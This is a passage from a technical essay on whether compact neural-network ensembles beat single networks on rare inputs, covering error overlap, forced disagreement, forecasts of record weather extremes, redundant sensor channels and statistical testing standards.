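Theisen and colleagues proved limits on what a vote can gain, based on their disagreement-error ratio (the rate of disagreement divided by one member's error rate). For a task with *K* classes,

$$\text{ratio} \;\ge\; \text{share of errors removed} \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{ratio} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

In the example of five networks with independent errors, each network is wrong on 30% of inputs and two networks disagree on 42%, so the ratio is 1.4, and voting removes 46% of the errors. When all five networks are wrong on the same 20% of inputs, the ratio is 0.58 and voting removes 29%. With many classes, the lower limit guarantees a gain only if the ratio is close to 1.5 or more. Below 1, the ratio mainly sets an upper limit on the gain.

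The proof assumes a condition that Theisen and colleagues call *competence*. Roughly, inputs on which just under half the members are wrong must be at least as common as inputs on which half or slightly more are wrong. When this condition holds, the vote is at least as accurate as the average member. They found that it held on every kind of task they tested, but only across whole datasets. The condition can easily fail on rare inputs, where most members may be wrong on most inputs.

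### Whether more capable models err more alike

More accurate networks disagree less often. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) found this in a pool of 304 image networks, where the most accurate designs made very similar predictions. Some of this agreement is automatic, since two networks that are each right on 99% of images can disagree on at most 2%. The disagreement-error ratio helps to show whether their remaining errors also overlap more.

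Theisen and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap does increase with size, at least in image networks. They trained ensembles of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different widths and training settings, and every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of networks large enough to fit all their training images. In simpler classifiers, the ratio peaked at the size just sufficient to fit the training data and fell as the models grew larger. The small members of a compact ensemble may therefore gain more from voting than large networks would, although each makes more errors on its own.

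Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' measurements of language models suggest the opposite, because the benefit of averaging shrank more slowly than the benefit of extra size. The evidence so far doesn't support a general rule that more capable models share a larger fraction of their errors.

### Forcing networks to disagree

Abe and colleagues found that training an ensemble's members to disagree, a possible remedy for shared errors, usually helped small networks but hurt large ones. They tested 574 ensembles, using four ways of rewarding or penalising disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it lowered accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s scored 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.10% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.16% with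 a strong one. Penalising disagreement was mostly harmless for large networks.

Training cannot restrict the disagreement to images that the ensemble would get wrong, because nobody knows in advance which new images those will be. If every member correctly gives "truck" a probability of 0.99, they can differ more only if at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which disagreement rose. Encouraging disagreement does less harm to small networks, because they make fewer confident, correct predictions. Ensembles that predict a number can benefit from disagreement, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

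Mixing network designs creates disagreement without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues found that this helped a little, but choosing more accurate members helped much more. This finding fits the success of VICAL, which trains its experts to be more consistent.

The amount of disagreement also does not show which member to rely on. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, combined five models that predict numbers and tested them on 12 datasets in which conditions had changed since training. The benefit of weighting the models differently for different kinds of input had a correlation of 0.02 with the amount of disagreement. A trial on about 200 labelled examples from the new conditions predicted that benefit with a correlation of 0.98. But a developer who had 200 labelled examples of a rare kind of input might do better to train on them.

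A different approach is to reward disagreement only on inputs unlike the training data. Wabartha, Durand and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks*, call their version DENN. They first train a reference network normally. Each member then learns to lower

$$L = L_{\text{error}} + \lambda L_{\text{similarity}}$$

where $L_{\text{error}}$ is the usual loss on the training data and $L_{\text{similarity}}$ measures how closely the member's answers match the reference network's on a separate set of unfamiliar inputs. These can be images from another collection or training images with added noise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

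On handwritten digits, DENN was 98.7% accurate and an ordinary ensemble was 98.6% accurate, so the penalty did not reduce accuracy on familiar inputs. When the test images showed letters instead, each member was still very confident, but the members gave different answers, so their average was highly uncertain. In another test, the networks learned to move a robot arm towards a red ball. An ordinary ensemble was more confident with a blue ball than with the red one, whereas DENN was less confident, even though its set of unfamiliar inputs had included only green balls.

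These results show that DENN can improve warnings, but they don't show that it is more accurate on rare inputs. Its members may disagree about an unfamiliar truck without most of them being right. The method also depends on choosing suitable unfamiliar inputs in advance. If the training data already includes a few trucks carrying trees, the ordinary loss pushes all the members towards the same answer for those trucks.

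### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides a large-scale test of whether models share a bias on extreme inputs. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three neural networks with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European weather centre ECMWF. A record was any value beyond anything in the data for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately.

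The networks were generally more accurate than HRES across all days, but less accurate on records. They underestimated record heat, and the error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behaved as if they had a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in their training data. They also found that the networks tended to forecast records at the same places and times, and took this as a sign of shared errors. This is weak evidence, because networks that correctly forecast the same records would also agree.

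If the networks did have such a ceiling, averaging them could not overcome it. Suppose that three models forecast 37, 38 and 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C. Their average is 38 °C. Replacing each forecast with the highest one can only raise the average, so

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} x_m \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_j x_j \;=\; \max_j x_j$$

where $x_m$ is the forecast of model *m*. The same limit applies to class probabilities. If no member gives "truck" more than 0.3, the average cannot exceed 0.3 either.

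Later work casts doubt on the ceiling. The three networks learned to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of this kind is too low on days selected for being extreme. Suppose the possible temperatures for a day follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The correct average forecast is 38 °C, but the outcomes above 40 °C average about 41.1 °C, and those above 42 °C average about 42.7 °C. The apparent error therefore grows from 3.1 to 4.7 degrees even though the forecast has no ceiling.

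Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the ranking on temperature records could reverse when they measured errors against a different reconstruction of the weather. HRES remained more accurate on wind records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to each model before comparing them. After this correction, two of the three networks, GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking levels.

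A fairer test uses ensembles whose members represent different possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for one learned ensemble and 11% to 21% for the other. The physics-based members shared the larger bias, and any average of them would have been too low on about four records in ten.

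Wessel and colleagues corrected the shared bias by using earlier forecasts to adjust the physics-based ensemble's average and spread. After the correction, only 9% to 16% of records exceeded every member, but the ensemble predicted more records than occurred. The learned ensembles' advantage was smaller against weather-station measurements, where 50% to 52% of records exceeded every learned member and 62% to 63% exceeded every physics-based one.

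These studies make it unlikely that learned models are generally unable to forecast beyond a local record. They do not show that the models can handle completely new conditions. A record temperature in one place may be ordinary in another, and a network trained on the whole world can learn from both. Better scores can also come from days without a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that about 99% of one learned ensemble's advantage in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred. The ensemble gave fewer false alarms but was hardly better when records did occur.

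### Two sensor channels

Shared causes matter even more for backups, whose purpose is to make joint failures extremely rare. Suppose that a car has two sensor channels, as Mobileye proposes, and that each fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both, the chance of a joint failure in any hour is

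$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

where *p* is the failure rate of one channel. With $p = 10^{-4}$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the first term is $10^{-6}$ and the second about $10^{-8}$. The car then loses both channels about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as the independent calculation predicts, although 99% of failures affect only one channel.

Halving both channels' failure rates would cut joint failures to a quarter if the channels failed independently, but here it cuts them only to about half. A third channel would not help against a cause that disables all three. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

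Instead of voting, engineers can compare the outputs of two channels to detect faults. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if two programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. This protects against a fault in either program if the fallback is safe, but not against a mistake that both make in the same way. If a camera channel and a lidar channel both miss a truck under branches, their outputs match and the comparison doesn't detect the error.

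A developer can estimate the share of one channel's failures that are joint by checking, each time that channel fails, whether the other was still working. Under the 3/*n* rule, about 300 failures of one channel without a joint failure would show with 95% confidence that the share is no more than 1%. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting them would take about 3 million hours of driving. The result would still apply only to the conditions in those hours, which might not include rare inputs such as a truck hauling trees.

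## What evidence would show that a compact ensemble is better on rare inputs

The claim that compact ensembles do better on rare inputs is too vague to test, because it leaves open the cost, the rival and the meaning of "rare". A testable version might be that, on classes with fewer than 20 training images, an ensemble makes fewer errors than the best single network of the same cost, and loses no more than one percentage point on classes with more than 100. In symbols,

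$$\text{err}_{\text{rare}}(E) < \text{err}_{\text{rare}}(S) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{err}_{\text{common}}(E) \le \text{err}_{\text{common}}(S) + \delta$$

where *E* is the ensemble, *S* is the single network, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable loss on common inputs. Researchers should fix $\delta$ and both groups of inputs before they see any results. They should also choose *S* on validation images, because choosing whichever single network scored best on the test images would give the single networks an unfair advantage.

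### Defining the tail

Researchers can define the tail by the number of training images or by a known condition such as snow. They should not define it by the models' own errors, because almost any model will seem to do better on the inputs that another model got most wrong. In Thuremella and colleagues' comparison of three trajectory models, MTR predicted final positions most accurately over all NuScenes cases. But on the tenth of cases that MTR predicted worst, its final positions were off by 20.85 metres on average, while those of the much smaller AutoBot and Wayformer were off by about 14. About a third of each model's worst cases were also not among the other two models' worst cases, so the published tail scores compare the models on partly different inputs.

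Each kind of rare input needs its own test set, because an ensemble might help with rare classes but not with odd examples of common classes or with familiar objects in fog. If the models were pretrained, a truck that is rare in a carmaker's clips may be common in the web images they learned from, so researchers should count examples in both collections where they can.

### Matching the costs

The ensemble and the models it is compared with should be equal in number of weights, computation per image, training computation and tuning effort. Few designs can match all four, so a study should at least report them. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that no single measure of efficiency is sufficient, and gives an example in which the ranking of three models reverses between measures. The ranking also reverses for two of Thuremella and colleagues' models. Wayformer has 11 times as many weights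 as AutoBot and needs almost six times as many operations, yet it took 17 milliseconds per prediction and AutoBot took 21.

Methods given the same budget can also use different amounts of computation. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three systems that choose and tune models automatically. Two of them stopped at the time limit, while the third checked it only when deciding whether to continue its loop, so it could run over. Reporting the time each system actually used would have revealed the difference.

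The computation spent on tuning is the easiest to overlook. If one method's settings are tuned extensively and another's are left at their defaults, the result measures tuning effort as much as quality, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each method needs a comparable chance to perform well, though their settings can differ. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) likewise advises researchers to give the baseline the same attention as their own method. An ensemble has extra settings, such as the number and width of its members, so a fair rule would be to give each side the same total computation for tuning.

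### The single networks to beat

The ensemble should be compared first with a larger single network that uses the ensemble's whole budget, and second with a single network trained with a rare-class remedy such as balanced softmax. Without the second comparison, the effect of a remedy used in the ensemble could be mistaken for a benefit of ensembling. A single network trained for rare classes can outscore an ensemble. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on long-tailed CIFAR-100, ProCo, a single network that learns partly by comparing images with each other, scored 52.8% overall, while two ensembles of experts, RIDE and SADE, scored 48.0% and 49.8%. The comparison is not clean, because ProCo was trained with stronger random alterations to its images, but it shows that an ensemble that beats a weak baseline can still lose to a stronger one.

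The third comparison should be with a fine-tuned pretrained model, since a developer would probably try one first. If that model exceeds the ensemble's budget, a fair comparison would use a smaller pretrained model or an ensemble that also starts from pretrained weights.

The last alternative to compare with the ensemble is a single network trained to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities, a method called *distillation*. If the distilled network is as accurate as the ensemble on rare inputs, the ensemble was useful for training but doesn't need to run in the car. Distillation may fail on rare inputs because the new network sees the ensemble's answers on only a few rare images, so it has to be tested on them.

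### Fresh test images

Researchers who repeatedly check their results on the same test images will eventually find settings that suit those images by luck. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five tasks. When they tuned one model on the test data and its competitors on separate validation data, 18 of the 40 models moved ahead of a competitor, compared with only 2 when they tuned every model on the test data. Tuning on test data is therefore most harmful when only one of the compared models is tuned that way, which can easily happen when researchers copy older results for the models they compare with their new ensemble.

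The inflation was only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, but 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with the smallest dataset of the five. Test sets of rare inputs are often even smaller, so their scores are probably inflated more. Fregonara and colleagues also tried only 30 random combinations of settings per run, and acknowledge that a researcher who adjusts a design step by step could inflate the score further. A new set of rare images that nobody has used to design or tune either side of the comparison avoids this inflation.

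### Comparing two networks image by image

Suppose that an ensemble and a single network classify the same 300 rare images:

| | Single network right | Single network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble right | 150 | 30 |
| Ensemble wrong | 18 | 102 |

The ensemble gets 180 right (60%) and the single network 168 (56%), a gain of 4 points. *McNemar's test* uses only the 48 images on which exactly one of them is right. If the two were equally accurate, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either one. The test statistic is

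$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-18)^2}{30+18} = 3.0$$

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of images that only the ensemble and only the single network got right. A statistic of 3.0 gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, meaning that two equally accurate networks would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, so the result is suggestive but not convincing. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends an exact calculation when *b* and *c* are below about 50, which here gives about 0.11.

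With the same proportions on 1,200 images, the counts are 120 and 72, the statistic is 12.0, and *p* is about 0.0005. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, which was −0.5 to 8.5 points, narrows to 1.7 to 6.3 points.

The table also shows that the ensemble was wrong on 102 (77%) of the 132 images that the single network got wrong. A study that reports only the two accuracies leaves out this overlap, which matters to anyone who hopes to use one model as a backup for the other.

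If the true gain is 4 points and the networks differ this often, a test on 300 images has only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. Reaching 80% would take about 800 images, and smaller gains would take many more. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, consider a 2-point gain between models that are both right or both wrong on 90% of examples. The chance of detecting it is about 25% with 500 examples and nearly 80% with 2,000. Small tests also exaggerate the gains they find, because only differences enlarged by chance reach significance. In the 500-example test, significant results would overstate the true gain by a factor of 1.9 on average.

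Published comparisons often fall short of this standard. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the difference was significant. The median test set had 500 images and the median gain was about one point of accuracy. Confirming a gain that small would take at least eight times as many images. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of the classification papers had more than a 5% chance of making a false claim. They had to assume how often the compared models were right on the same images, but the conclusion held across a range of assumptions.

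### Repeating the training

McNemar's test compares two particular trained models. As *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) points out, a claim about two *methods* requires several training runs of each, because another run could reverse the result. The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. If the standard deviation is 0.80 points, as Gupta and colleagues found for rare categories on LVIS, researchers would need about a dozen runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point.

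The second half of the testable statement, that the ensemble does not lose too much accuracy on common inputs, needs a different kind of test, in which the whole confidence interval for the loss has to lie below $\delta$. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because a small experiment could miss a large loss. If $\delta$ is one point, an interval from −0.4 to 0.8 passes, but an interval from −2 to 3 fails, even though it includes zero.

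Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, calculated how many runs such a test needs. Their example compares two ways of training a network to recognise unfamiliar images, with two runs of each and a margin of 0.01 in AUC. If the methods performed identically, that experiment would have had only about a 3% chance of showing that they differ by less than the margin. An 80% chance would take 12 runs of each. Their test rules out larger differences in either direction, but the ensemble only has to be no worse than the margin allows. Testing for that alone would take about nine runs of each under the same assumptions.

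These numbers depend on the variation between runs, which researchers usually have to estimate from a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai tried this on a public collection of 1,000 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Planning from pilots of five runs per method gave a success rate of 60% to 66% instead of the intended 80%, partly because small pilots often didn't include any of the occasional very bad runs. Planning from a deliberately high estimate of the variation raised the rate to between 78% and 80%, but required more runs.

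Comparing an ensemble with four rivals, with 12 runs of each, would take 60 runs before tuning, and each ensemble run trains several members. This is feasible for small networks. Fregonara and colleagues trained all 36,000 of their models in about 8,000 hours on graphics chips. Large pretrained models would require far more computation, so researchers may have to settle for fewer runs and wider intervals.

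### Testing many groups

A study that reports 20 rare groups has many chances to find a gain by luck. If the ensemble has no real advantage on any of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each *p*-value has to be below 0.0025. The gain on 1,200 images would meet this threshold, but the one on 300 would not. The correction also makes real gains easier to miss, so detecting the 4-point gain with 80% probability would take about 1,500 images in each group instead of 800. Naming one main tail in advance and treating the other groups as exploratory would avoid most of this increase.

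Claiming that a compact ensemble is better on at least one of these tails requires a correction for multiple comparisons, because a single lucky result could support the claim. No correction is needed to claim that it is better on all of them, since every comparison must then favor the ensemble. This second claim is harder to establish, but it is closer to what advocates of compact ensembles usually mean.

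### What a safety claim would need

Fewer errors do not always mean less harm. Suppose the 30 images that only the ensemble got right all show parked trucks, and missing a parked truck has a severity score of 1. Of the 18 images that only the single network got right, 14 also show parked trucks, but four show trucks moving into the car's lane, and missing one of those scores 10. The ensemble avoids errors with a total severity of 30 but adds errors with a total severity of 54. Evidence for a safety claim must therefore weight errors by severity, using weights fixed before the test.

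The ensemble must also produce its predictions in time. Thuremella and colleagues' three models took 101 milliseconds together, compared with 64 for MTR alone. A car at 45 mph travels about 0.7 metres in the extra 37 milliseconds. The models ran one after another on a data-centre chip, so running them in parallel could be faster, but a car's computer might be slower. Testers should measure the slowest responses on the hardware the car will use.

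A test should also cover what the car does when the ensemble's members disagree. König, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *Techniques for Reliable, Safe and Robust AI Applications*, recommend that a driving system switch to a safe alternative when it is uncertain. The test should count how many of the ensemble's errors came with a warning and how often the car slowed down needlessly. It should make the same counts for a single network's own confidence, since Abe and colleagues found that disagreement added little to it. Some failures would produce no warning. In several of Thuremella and colleagues' failed predictions, one model was confident and wrong, and its confidence gave it extra weight in the average. König and colleagues also call for tests of how predictions change under noise, partial obstruction and bad weather, and for records that auditors can trace.

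Finally, good benchmark results often fail to carry over to deployed systems, as Vaquet, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Performance*. A carmaker could therefore run both the ensemble and its rival on the same drives while letting only one of them control the car. To compare the two with McNemar's test, people need to label only the images on which they give different answers, which might be 2,000 out of a million. Those labels would not reveal errors that both networks share, so people should also label a random sample of the images on which the two agree. That sample would probably still miss a rare shared error, such as mistaking a tree-hauling truck for a tree.

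### How existing studies score

The table compares five studies on the requirements that are easiest to check from published results. RIDE, by Wang and colleagues, meets the most requirements. But the single network it was compared with used only one technique for rare classes, and pretrained models have improved greatly since 2020. Brigato and Iocchi matched computing resources most carefully, but their data had no common classes.

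| Study | Tail fixed in advance | Cost matched | Strong single-network rivals | Common inputs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (RIDE) | Yes, by training count | Partly: two experts match one network's computation | Partly: one network with the same rare-class loss | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues (VICAL) | Yes, by training count | No: experts keep their full width on CIFAR-100 | Partly: one network with the same consistency training | Yes |
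| Brigato and Iocchi | No tail: all classes equally scarce | Yes: equal operations, similar weights | Partly: deep and wide networks, and GLICO | No common classes |
| Ko and colleagues | No, except for blond men: classes ranked by accuracy | No: 20 times the computation | No: one network of the members' size | Yes, as the most accurate classes |
| Thuremella and colleagues | No: each model's own worst cases | No for three models; the smaller pair costs less than MTR | Partly: one larger network of another design | Only as part of the overall error |
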